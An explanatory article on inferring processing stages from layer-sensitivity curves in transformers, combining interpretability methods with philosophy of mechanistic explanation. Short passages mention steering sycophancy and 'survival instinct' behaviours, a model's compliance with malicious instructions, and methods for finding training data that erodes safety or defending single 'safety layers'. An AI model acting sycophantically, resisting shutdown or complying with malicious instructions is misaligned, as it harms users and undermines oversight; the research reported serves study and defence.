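# Inferring processing stages from layer-sensitivity curves in neural networks

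## Layers, interventions and the shapes of the curves

A layer-sensitivity curve plots how much a neural network's output changes when a researcher disturbs one layer at a time. The networks here are transformers, the design behind most current large language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, often read the curves as rough maps of that stack. If disturbing a layer makes the output much worse, something important seems to happen there.

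### The residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector called its embedding. Each layer then updates the vector at every position in two steps. Attention first brings in information from the vectors at other positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

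Neither step replaces the vector; each adds to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the arithmetic for the usual modern layer. Attention computes its output from a rescaled copy of the incoming vector, and the layer adds that output to the vector. The MLP computes its output from a rescaled copy of the new sum, and the layer adds that too. If x(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and f(x(l)) is the total of the two outputs, the whole layer comes to

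x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

with a different f, learned in training, at each layer. The running vector x is the residual stream. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Written out for three layers, the update gives

x(3) = x(0) + f₀(x(0)) + f₁(x(1)) + f₂(x(2)).

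The residual stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that whatever a layer adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Layer 20 can use what layer 3 wrote without the sixteen layers in between having to pass it on. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix, which picks out certain directions, and "writes" to the stream by multiplying its result by an output matrix, which adds along certain directions. Multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives the strength of the link between the two. Elhage and colleagues call these products "virtual weights", and every pair of layers has them.

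Unlike a station on an assembly line, which receives only the previous station's output, a layer in a stack of this kind receives everything that earlier layers wrote to the stream, even if a researcher deletes the layer just before it. But the terms of the sum are not independent. The input to f₂ already contains the outputs of f₀ and f₁, so a change at the bottom of the stack can alter what every later layer computes.

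### Sweeps and outcome measures

In a layer sweep, a researcher applies the same intervention to one layer at a time and records its effect on the output. Plotting effect against layer gives the layer-sensitivity curve. Because models differ in their number of layers, the horizontal axis often shows relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 24 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

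Most of the curves come from three kinds of intervention.

- **Ablation** removes a layer, a component or a direction in the stream, to see what the output loses. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, which amounts to setting x(l+1) equal to x(l).
- **Activation patching** replaces an internal state with the state from another run, to see what that state carries. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a researcher saves a state while the model reads "The Louvre is in", pastes it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.
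- **Steering** adds a chosen direction, the steering vector, to the stream, to push the output towards some property. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, made theirs by subtraction: at each layer, the average state for "February" minus the average state for "January" gives a vector for turning the one month into the other.

The researcher also needs a number to stand for "the effect on the output". Accuracy is the share of answers that the model gets right. Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens, with no notion of a right answer. If P(t) is the probability of token t in the normal run and Q(t) its probability after the intervention, then

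KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)),

summed over all tokens. It is zero when the intervention changes nothing.

This choice of metric can change the shape of the curve. The logits are close to a linear function of the final stream, so a layer that adds a fixed amount to the right answer's logit gets about the same score whatever the other layers have done. With probabilities, the score also depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its initial value. Accuracy is cruder still, since it doesn't register an improvement until the right answer ranks first. In Heimersheim and Nanda's sweep of GPT-2 medium, on a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, the rank of the correct answer jumps at around layer 15. Its probability jumps at around layer 17, where the logit difference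 rises only modestly. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured a similar gap in GPT-2 XL. In one patching experiment, the last token of the subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 in probability and only 1.22 in logit difference.

A sweep in *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) is the clearest example of how the same intervention can look like a gradual process or a threshold, depending on what is measured. Both measurements came from the same forward passes, across 48 patched pairs of runs. The overlap between the five likeliest next tokens with and without the patch fell gradually from 0.97 at the first layers to about 0.67 by layer 32. The change in the model's final-layer state stayed flat at first, then rose sharply from layer 8.

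### The shapes and what people infer from them

A **sharp peak** is a large effect at one layer or a narrow band, with little effect elsewhere. Researchers usually infer that a processing stage is localized there. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) makes this inference unusually directly. Wietrzykowski overwrote each layer of a 135-million-parameter model with the average of its two neighbours and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, on ten English sentences. For 20 of the 30 layers, perplexity rose by less than 30 percent or not at all. For layer 11 it rose by 63,419 percent, and Wietrzykowski labelled that layer the "model brain" and layer 10 "deep reasoning". The damage is real, but the experiment didn't test reasoning, so the labels are based only on the height of the peak.

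The effect of steering also peaks at particular layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that steering works best at layers 11–13 in Llama 2 and at layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen2.5, clearly later in both absolute and relative depth. In Llama 2, the best layer is 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviours.

On a **broad plateau**, the effect barely changes over many consecutive layers, and people usually conclude that the computation is spread across them. Lad and colleagues found a low plateau in the middle layers, where deleting any single layer did little to the predictions, whereas deleting the first layer wrecked them. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of how gender-associated phrasing in a prompt affects the reply, reports a high plateau. Patching any of layers 0 to 7 gave a KL divergence between 6.4 and 6.6, which then fell to about 5.4 at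 layer 22. The paper infers localizable representations in the early layers and proposes them as targets for reducing bias. The drop from 6.5 to 5.4 is weak evidence for this, because patching the later layers still produces more than four-fifths of the early effect.

A curve with **two peaks** naturally suggests two stages with something less important between them. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) obtained such a curve from a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The peaks, at layers 0–8 and 18–25, fit the idea that the model first retrieves a fact and then decodes it into words. After follow-up experiments, they rejected the later peak as an artefact of restoring ten layers at once.

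A **step** is a high effect up to some depth and a low one beyond it, or the reverse. People tend to read the edge as the point where an operation finishes or begins. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's yes-or-no answer influences its next answers. Patching the first token of the answer at the embedding reproduces the whole influence, while patching it at later layers reproduces less and less once later positions have picked up the information. The edge has a fairly clear meaning here, because it marks when the information leaves that position. Haim and McNamee found two steps that cross. Altering the month in a calendar question changed the answer when done in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and altering the state behind the predicted month changed it in the last third.

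### Stages in sequence or spread computation

These readings rest on two views of what depth is for. In the first, the network is divided into stages, which are contiguous groups of layers that each perform an identifiable operation. Layers within a stage depend more on each other than on layers outside it, a property that theorists of complex systems call near-decomposability. Lad and colleagues propose four stages, the first of which assembles tokens into words and names and the last of which sharpens the prediction.

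*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) provides some of the better evidence for boundaries between stages. It skipped, and separately repeated, every contiguous block of layers in a pretrained model. Accuracy collapsed when a skipped or repeated block straddled layer 6, while skipping blocks past layer 25 did almost no harm. A separate comparison of the output distributions at each layer put boundaries at the same two depths. Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence than a sharp change in a single curve, but it doesn't show what the layers on either side of a boundary do.

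The rival view is that an operation is spread over many layers in small steps, with no boundary where it begins or ends. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training linear maps from every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to every layer of its 14-billion-parameter relative. If the deeper model used its extra layers for new operations, some of those layers should have had no good match in the shallower one. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best throughout, as though the larger model did the same work in finer steps. They also skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later layers' computations very little, although the second-half layers mattered for the prediction. These layers therefore seem to make separate small corrections more than they form a chain of operations.

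Intermediate cases between the two pictures are possible. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries of their stages fuzzy, allow that more than one stage can run at once, and expect particular kinds of token to follow their own paths. Csordás and colleagues, who make the main case for spread computation, report an abrupt change about halfway up Llama 3.1 70B. Around that point the layers' contributions shrink relative to the residual stream, and the layers switch from mostly erasing what the stream contains to strengthening it. A network could well have one real boundary with spread computation on both sides. This makes it hard to infer a network's processing from its curves, since a plateau might come from many small steps or from two overlapping stages whose combined effect is flat.

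### Acting on one layer

The question matters in practice because engineers use such maps to choose layers, and safety work has many examples. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes a method for finding training examples that would erode a model's safety. It rescales one layer at a time, counts how often the model's refusals change, and selects a single "safety-sensitive" layer (13 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 18 in Qwen2.5). *MMAligner* (2026), a method for models that take images as well as text, picks the layer where safe and unsafe prompts look least alike and defines its training objective at that layer. *SLDR* (2026) repairs a model after malicious fine-tuning through a small set of safety-sensitive layers.

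A method of this sort can work even if the belief behind it is wrong. Of all the layers tried in Llama 3, the filtering method picked out the most harmful training examples when it used layer 13. This supports using layer 13 to detect harmful examples, but it doesn't show that refusal happens there. If refusal arises over many layers, a defence that protects only one may leave the model open to attack through the others.

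A curve shows where the output is sensitive to a disturbance, which may not be where the model performs the operation. Cutting a power cable darkens a house, even though the cable doesn't generate the power. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a late peak in a model's compliance with malicious instructions. They concluded that the signal had arrived from earlier layers, so the peak marked where an intervention had a strong effect rather than where the decision was made. A weak effect can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer shifted the model's internal state at that layer, but the shift faded within a few layers and the behaviour did not change. Steering across a range of layers did affect the output.

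## What it takes to say that a process is located in some layers

In the nineteenth century, neurologists inferred what a brain region does from the abilities patients lost when a lesion destroyed it, and critics objected that the loss might have other causes. Since the 1990s, a group of philosophers of science, often called the new mechanists, have worked out what such inferences require. Most of their standards also apply to transformer layers, although differences between transformers and brains change some of the conclusions.

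### Parts and operations

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations, and their organization. The heart's parts include four chambers and four valves. The chambers contract and relax, the valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and the heart pumps only because these operations happen in the right order.

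There are two ways to decompose a mechanism, whether on paper or in the laboratory. A structural decomposition divides the system into parts, while a functional decomposition breaks down what the whole system does into simpler operations. Different fields often produce the two separately. The cell biologist George Palade described the folded inner membrane of the mitochondrion in 1952, several years before researchers understood what the folds were for. Conversely, a biochemist can list the reactions that break down glucose without knowing which enzyme drives each one.

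Localization connects the two decompositions by assigning an operation to the part that performs it. Once biologists had placed the main operations of cell respiration in different parts of the cell, each decomposition supported the other. Bechtel and Abrahamsen illustrate this with the Golgi apparatus, a case where evidence about an operation settled whether a part was real. Many biologists suspected that this cell structure was an artefact of staining, and Palade and Albert Claude argued as much in 1949. The doubts ended when Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell concentrates them for secretion.

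### Why a layer need not match an operation

Most ways of dividing a system don't give useful parts. One could dice any system into cubes, for example, but no single cube would do anything that helps explain the whole. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who borrow this example from the philosopher Carl Craver, use "working parts" for the pieces that do perform an operation.

A network's designers divide it into layers before training begins. Training then adjusts the weights of all the layers together to improve the predictions, and that objective doesn't reward a match between layers and operations. One layer contains many attention heads and thousands of MLP neurons, which may serve unrelated purposes, and a single operation may need several layers. If Csordás and colleagues are right that a deeper Qwen model does the same work as a shallower one in finer steps, then what one layer does depends partly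 on how many layers the designers chose.

Layers are still better candidates than cubes. Each has a definite input and output. The attention heads within a layer run in parallel, so none can use another's result until a later layer. An operation that needs two attention steps in sequence therefore takes at least two layers. The architecture limits how operations can be spread across layers, but many arrangements are still possible.

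Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They warn that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organized at whatever level their method gave good results. One check is to repeat the analysis on other models. Hu and colleagues cite findings that an algorithm can stay much the same across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. If an operation sits in layer 9 of one model and in layer 12 of a retrained copy, the operation may be real, but "layer 9" would be the wrong unit for a theory of it.

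The same caution applies to choosing the list of operations. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, discusses James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two arms on a spindle swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage then closes the steam valve. A programmer would probably write separate steps for measuring the speed and comparing it with a target, but the governor's parts don't correspond to those steps. Bechtel concludes that one should first describe what the parts do in their own terms and then explain how this serves the whole. When Wietrzykowski labelled a layer "deep reasoning", he took the operation from a list of things people do without first describing what the layer computes.

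### From direct localization to integrated systems

Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) is the standard account of how biologists identify working parts. It treats decomposition and localization as heuristics, or shortcuts for searching among too many possible explanations. As Ylikoski summarizes their view in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, heuristics are efficient because they build in assumptions about the subject, but those assumptions cause systematic errors where they are false. Someone who assumes that a network has stages will tend to interpret every peak in a layer-sensitivity curve as a stage.

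Research often begins with **direct localization**, which assigns a whole task to one part of a system. In 1861, for example, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. Calling a layer a "safety layer" is also a direct localization. Ylikoski points out that even a correct direct localization identifies what produces the effect without explaining how. The same question then has to be asked about the part itself.

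**Complex localization** divides the task into component operations and assigns them to different parts. Carl Wernicke did this for language in 1874, when he assigned several language tasks to different brain areas. The four stages that Lad and colleagues propose for language models have the same form. Bechtel notes that these accounts usually assume processing in one direction. When researchers discover feedback, they move to a model of an **integrated system**, whose components perform different operations but continually influence each other. His example is the macaque visual system, which has 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of those possible.

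A transformer has no feedback within a single forward pass, since later layers cannot affect earlier ones. Its layers are still closely integrated, because they all share the residual stream and later components can sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones (self-repair).

According to Ylikoski, a complex localization doesn't need to occupy one continuous region, and the regions involved can serve other functions too. An operation carried out by particular attention heads in layers 5, 12 and 20 would therefore be well localized, even though no stage performs it. A stage must also consist of contiguous layers that depend mostly on each other.

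### Near-decomposability

That extra condition comes from Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, then after a few hours those within a room will nearly agree, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

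Simon writes the heat flow as a matrix, where the entry r(i,j) is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. When the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. A system with this pattern is nearly decomposable. The better the approximation one wants, the smaller ε has to be, and the fewer systems qualify.

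We can write r(i,j) for how strongly a change in layer i's output affects what layer j computes. Later layers don't affect earlier ones, so a four-layer network has six links to consider. If r(1,2) is 0.9, r(3,4) is 0.8 and the other four are 0.05, layers 1 and 2 form one group and layers 3 and 4 form another. If all six are about 0.4, there is no good place to draw a boundary.

A layer-sensitivity curve has one value per layer, but a network of N layers has N(N−1)/2 links between pairs of layers. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, the curve has 80 values and the network has 3,160 links. Researchers have to measure those links in other experiments.

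Only part of Simon's account applies to layers. The rooms in his example exchange heat for days, while each layer acts once per pass and never reaches equilibrium with its neighbours. The block pattern does apply, and Simon allowed exceptions to it. He thought the economy was nearly decomposable except for consumption, which has strong links to most other subsystems. The first layer of a transformer may be a similar exception, since the other layers can form clear groups even if they all depend on it.

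Simon also gave a reason to expect near-decomposability in living things, but it is much weaker for trained networks. He imagined two watchmakers who assemble watches of about 1,000 parts and lose any unstable work when they are interrupted. With one interruption per hundred steps, the watchmaker who adds parts singly finishes a watch about 44 times in a million attempts. The other builds stable assemblies of about ten parts and completes each assembly 90 percent of the time. Simon argued that evolution likewise favours designs built from stable parts. Training, however, starts with a complete network and adjusts all of it at once, so it does not require stable intermediate assemblies.

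Specialization can still arise during training. Bechtel describes a 1991 model by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto with three small networks and a gate that chose between them. During learning, one network came to identify where a letter was and another which letter it was. But the designers had separated the three networks beforehand, and nobody separates the layers of an ordinary language model this way. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether layers form groups.

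### Sums and organized wholes

Layers can differ greatly in importance without forming an organized system. The philosopher William Wimsatt distinguished organized systems from aggregates. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, give two signs that a property, such as the concentration of a fluid, belongs to an aggregate. It changes in proportion to the parts added or removed, and it stays the same when the parts trade places. Their example of organization is two toothpicks stacked so that they can catapult a raisin, which neither could do alone.

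The final vector in the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, but a transformer would behave like an aggregate of its layers only if each layer contributed the same amount whatever the others did. Suppose deleting layer 10 lowers the right answer's logit by 2 and deleting layer 14 lowers it by 3. If the two layers contribute independently, deleting both will lower it by 5. If layer 10 matters only because layer 14 uses its output, the drop will be 3. If each layer partly compensates when the other is deleted, the drop might be 9.

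All three cases give the same two points on a layer-sensitivity curve, because a sweep never deletes both layers at once. This matters most for the second half of the stack, where the results of Csordás and colleagues suggest that layers make separate corrections. If they do, those layers are closer to an aggregate than to a stage, however high the curve is.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

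Craver's test for whether a part of a system belongs to the mechanism for a given behaviour is mutual manipulability. The part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour, and vice versa. For example, a neuroscientist might disable a brain region and find that memory suffers, then give people a memory task and find that the region becomes more active. Povich and Craver regard passing the test as sufficient but not necessary. The walls around an engine's pistons belong to the mechanism, though they don't change as it runs, and a part with a backup can fail without affecting the whole.

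The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) sets out the main objection. To show that one thing causes another, an experimenter should change only the first and see whether the second follows. But a whole consists of its parts, so nobody can change what the whole does without changing at least one part. Philosophers call an intervention that changes both at once "fat-handed". When the region is active during the memory task, its activity is part of the remembering, so it can't also be an effect of it. Several philosophers have therefore proposed a different criterion, on which a component is a link in the causal chain between the system's input and its output. Under this criterion, the two experiments test ordinary causal claims about sections of that chain.

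The objection matters in practice for layers. The obvious way to change a model's behaviour from the top is to change the prompt, which changes the state at every layer. Every layer would then pass that half of the test, which therefore doesn't distinguish between them. The causal-chain criterion is also too easy to satisfy when applied to whole layers, because nearly all of them lie between the input and the output.

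The claim that a process is located in some layers needs more evidence when it concerns a particular piece of information. With the prompts about the Louvre and the Colosseum, a researcher can ask whether swapping the landmarks changes what layer 15 adds to the stream, and whether pasting that change alone into the original run changes the answer from one city to the other. Activation patching can test this if the researcher patches only the layer's own output. Patching the whole stream after layer 15 also copies in everything the earlier layers added.

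### Four claims about a layer

Papers about layer curves often run together four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | The output changes when someone disturbs the network at layer l. | A sweep with a stated intervention, metric and set of prompts |
| **Relevance** | Layer l's own contribution makes a difference to the behaviour in question. | Interventions on that contribution, comparisons with other behaviours, and checks for backups |
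| **Role** | Layer l performs operation O. | A definite account of O, and results that rival accounts would not predict |
| **Stage** | A contiguous group of layers performs O and depends mostly on its own members. | Evidence of the group's role, and measurements of the links within and across its boundary |

A single curve is direct evidence only of sensitivity. Even a claim about sensitivity has to specify the measurement, since Hu and colleagues stress that every inference about a mechanism depends on how the researcher measured it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* reports a gradual curve on one metric and a threshold on another, and both are correct descriptions of sensitivity.

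The curve gives partial evidence of relevance. A high point means that something on the way to the output passes through that layer, but the effect may have little to do with the behaviour under study. Overwriting layer 11 of Wietrzykowski's model did such general damage that it would probably ruin both arithmetic and translation, so the result can't show that the layer is specifically relevant to reasoning. A low point is no better as evidence of irrelevance, because another layer may have taken over.

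Finding that a layer's state contains the relevant information doesn't help much either. Hu and colleagues point to work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the objects.

Hu and colleagues argue that the same effect can fit several accounts of what a component does, so showing that a component is relevant doesn't establish its role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden loss disturbs circuits further along, so the immediate effect overstates what the region itself contributes. Similarly, disturbing a layer can send later layers a vector unlike any they received in training, and their response may cause some of the damage at the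 output.

Hu and colleagues say that, to establish a role, researchers should state the operation and work out what else it predicts, including which quantities should stay the same. Suppose a sweep peaks at layer 20 when a model answers "Which month comes three months after February?" Layer 20 might do the addition, or earlier layers might have already worked out "May", with layer 20 only moving it to the position where the model will write its answer. Both explanations predict the peak, but they predict different results if one changes the "three" to a "four" in the stream just before layer 20. The answer should become "June" if layer 20 does the addition, and stay "May" if it only moves the result.

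Hu and colleagues use a mouse experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) for the step from role to organization. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a region of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. Each half might maintain this activity independently, back up the other, or need the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggested that the halves are partly redundant modules, either of which can maintain the preparatory activity and restore it in the other. A layer sweep is like silencing only one half, repeated at many layers. Learning how layers depend on each other also requires disturbing them in combination.

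Researchers don't have to establish the four claims in order. A group of layers may perform an operation that no layer in it performs alone, so researchers can have good evidence for a stage without identifying a role for any single layer. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* used block-skipping experiments to find likely boundaries before anyone had established what the groups of layers on either side do.

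### How much interaction localization can bear

If every layer strongly affected every other, there would be no stages in Simon's sense. The same problem arises for brains, and Bechtel (2012), in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, argues that a weaker form of localization is still possible despite it.

Bechtel's argument relies on two measures of a network. The clustering coefficient is the share of possible connections among a node's neighbours that exist. The characteristic path length is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two nodes. Both are high in a regular grid and low in a randomly wired network. The cortex of monkeys and cats is a small-world network, which combines high clustering with short paths. Its clusters can specialize, but activity elsewhere in the network is only a few steps away and can change what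 they do. Bechtel concludes that brain regions are less independent than Simon's model requires.

Bechtel treats a localization claim such as "MT detects motion" as a first approximation, not a mistake. Recording, stimulation and lesion studies all indicate that MT, a visual area, plays a part in detecting motion. But its processing also varies with rhythms from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and these rhythms differ between waking and the early stages of sleep. For Bechtel, the next task is to describe how the rest of the brain alters MT's contribution.

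Bechtel's two measures are of little use for transformers, because the residual stream connects each layer directly to every later one. Counting connections would give the shortest possible paths and complete clustering in any model. To find out whether some layers form a group, a researcher would have to measure how strong the connections are. But Bechtel's weaker kind of localization applies well to transformers. A researcher could say that layers 12–16 contribute most to refusal on a certain kind of prompt, given what the earlier layers usually write to the residual stream, rather than that refusal happens in those layers. The researcher could then test this claim by changing what the earlier layers write.

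Silberstein and Chemero (2013) go further. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, they argue that systems neuroscience already contains good explanations in which both decomposition and localization fail. Bechtel (1997), answering an earlier version of this view, objects that its supporters compare completely isolated modules with a completely interconnected whole and overlook everything in between. Language models look like an intermediate case so far, since skipping blocks of layers does far more damage at some depths than at others.

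White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, objects instead to Simon's criterion itself, arguing that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to look for in biochemical pathways. A biochemist who studies the parts of a pathway in isolation needs them to obey the same causal laws when they are back in the pathway. White calls this "causal law modularity" and suspects that many pathways lack it because their local laws are so sensitive to context.

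In one sense a transformer's layers have this property automatically. With its weights fixed, a layer gives the same output for the same input, whether it runs inside the model or alone. This is true even during self-repair, when the later layers apply the same functions to a changed input. White's objection therefore holds for layers up to a point, in that strong links between them don't prevent anyone from studying one separately.

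The generalizations that interpretability researchers care about are less reliable. "Layer 13 detects harmful requests" might be true for blunt requests and false for disguised ones, if earlier layers represent the two differently. White's question of whether a law holds across contexts is therefore the right test for claims about a layer's role, but near-decomposability is still the relevant test for claims about stages, because it is part of the definition of a stage.

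## What each kind of intervention measures

Language models are sometimes more likely to use a word after being told not to. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes two sweeps of the same model to find the layers that cause this effect. Both sweeps copied a state from a run without the instruction into a run with it, at one token position and one layer at a time.

The first sweep copied the whole residual stream. On prompts where the model had obeyed, the patch changed the word's probability by less than 0.01 at every layer up to 17. At later layers it raised the probability, slightly at first and then by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. The second sweep copied only each layer's attention output, and the patch changed the probability by no more than 0.10 at any layer.

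Both curves are correct. The first includes everything that earlier layers wrote to the stream at that position, while the second includes one attention step. A reader might conclude from the first curve alone that the last layers suppress the word, or from the second alone that no layer does much.

Six kinds of intervention produce most layer curves.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays intact | Question it answers |
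|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer deletion** | The stream skips layer l | All other weights, and what earlier layers wrote | How much does the output lose without this layer? |
| **Replacement** | Layer i runs with layer j's weights | All other weights | Can layer j do layer i's work? |
| **Interchange** | Layers i and j trade places | Every layer still runs once | Does the order of the two layers matter? |
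| **Whole-stream patch** | The full vector at one position and depth | The other positions, and all weights | Has the information reached this position yet? |
| **Component patch** | The output of one layer, attention step or MLP | What earlier layers wrote | Does this component add the information? |
| **Direction ablation** | The part of the stream along one direction | All other directions | Is the output sensitive to this direction? |

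Deletion, replacement and interchange alter the network itself, so they affect every position in every prompt, whereas patching alters a state within a single run. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that researchers treat both kinds of intervention as evidence that a component carries a behaviour, although the two need not agree. Self-repair is one reason they may give different results.

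### Deleting, replacing and interchanging layers

Deleting a layer removes its own contribution and also changes what later layers compute, so the resulting damage combines both effects. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) separates them. One intervention deletes a layer throughout generation. Another subtracts the layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recomputes only that later layer, which isolates its direct use of the contribution.

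Deleting a layer may cause some damage that has nothing to do with what the layer computes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, therefore compares each deletion with an arbitrary disturbance of the same size at the same place. Only the damage beyond what the arbitrary disturbance causes is evidence about that particular block.

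Replacement and interchange compare layers in pairs. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, defines a distance for each. Let P be the model's normal distribution over next tokens, P[i←j] the distribution after layer j's weights overwrite layer i's, and P[i↔j] the distribution after the two layers trade weights. Averaging over a set of prompts,

replacement distance = max( mean KL(P‖P[i←j]), mean KL(P‖P[j←i]) )

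interchange distance = mean KL(P‖P[i↔j]).

The replacement distance between two layers is the worse result from substituting each for the other, because layer 4 might substitute well for layer 5 but not the other way round.

Two layers can have a small interchange distance but a large replacement distance. Suppose layer 10 adds 2 to the logit for "Paris" and layer 11 adds 3 to the logit for "Rome", each regardless of what the other does. Interchanging them doesn't change the output. Overwriting layer 10 with a copy of layer 11 removes the 2 from "Paris" and adds 6 to "Rome" instead of 3. A small interchange distance therefore shows that the order of two layers hardly matters, even if they do different things. A small replacement distance is better evidence that they do the same thing, though it can also mean that neither does much.

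Garcia used 100 prompts to measure the replacement distance for all 276 pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. Of these pairs, 98 fell below 0.10, Garcia's threshold for similar layers. Layers 3–12 form a core of similar layers, and nine of the ten closest pairs lie within layers 4–8. Layers 0–2 and 13–23 form separate blocks.

The first layer is clearly distinct, with a distance of 2.60 even from its neighbour. Garcia describes the last layer as equally distinct and reports distances above 2.0 for every pair that includes it. That can't be right for the last two layers, since the paper also reports distances below 0.10 for every adjacent pair except layers 0 and 1.

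A matrix of these distances has a block along the diagonal, much like Simon's matrix of heat flows. But Garcia's entries measure how similar the parts are, whereas Simon's measure how strongly they affect each other. Ten interchangeable layers are at least as consistent with computation spread across those layers as with a stage.

Deleting layers from the same model gives a different result. Removing layer 5, in the middle of the core, raised perplexity by 5.1 percent, and removing layer 15, outside the core, raised it by 5.4 percent. These two points on a deletion curve would not reveal the boundary.

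Merging layers 4 and 5, the closest pair, into one layer with averaged weights raised perplexity by 677 percent. Layers can evidently compute similar functions even when their weights can't be averaged without harm. This is another reason to doubt Wietrzykowski's "model brain", since averaging the neighbouring layers may itself have caused some of the damage.

For adjacent layers of GPT-2 Medium, replacement and interchange give about the same distances. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they differ. Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers at most three apart. Eighteen pairs, mostly in layers 15–30, had an interchange distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. Layers 25 and 26, for example, had an interchange distance of 0.056 and a replacement distance of 0.334.

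The choice of measure affected which layers Garcia could safely remove. Removing three layers picked by interchange distance raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity by 10.2 percent, against 48.1 percent for three picked by replacement distance. However, in a smaller test on adjacent pairs, replacement distance correlated more strongly with the damage from deleting single layers (a rank correlation of 0.78, against 0.62). A measure can rank most layers well and still be inaccurate at the end of the ranking used to choose layers for pruning.

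In Llama 3.1 8B, interchange and replacement performed about equally well as measures for choosing which layers to remove. Removing three layers caused 40.3 percent degradation with interchange and 39.1 percent with replacement, and removing five caused about 85 percent with either. However, the three most redundant layers were 24–26 by interchange and 9–11 by replacement. Removing three layers at random caused 40.4 percent degradation, so the three-layer results are weak evidence for either measure. With five layers, random removal was much worse than using either measure, at 142 percent.

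Garcia scored the Llama layers with fewer and shorter prompts than the Qwen layers, so the distances in the two models aren't strictly comparable. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, the average gap between replacement and interchange distances grew from 0.034 at the start of training to 0.403 at the end. Training therefore seems to make neighbouring layers harder to substitute for each other, but it seems to affect the importance of their order much less.

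### Patching the whole stream: an example with eight layers

Patching raises a different problem because the residual stream accumulates the layers' outputs. Suppose an eight-layer model is completing "The Colosseum is in". At first, information about the landmark is available only at the subject token. In layer 5, attention copies it to the last token, where the model produces its answer.

A researcher saves the stream at the last token during a run on "The Louvre is in" and pastes it into the run on the Colosseum, at the input of each layer in turn. The score is 0 if the answer stays "Rome" and 1 if it becomes "Paris". Patching at the input of layer 5 or earlier gives a score of 0, because the last token doesn't yet hold the landmark and layer 5 then copies "Colosseum" from the subject token. From the input of layer 6 onwards, the saved stream contains the Louvre, so the score is 1.

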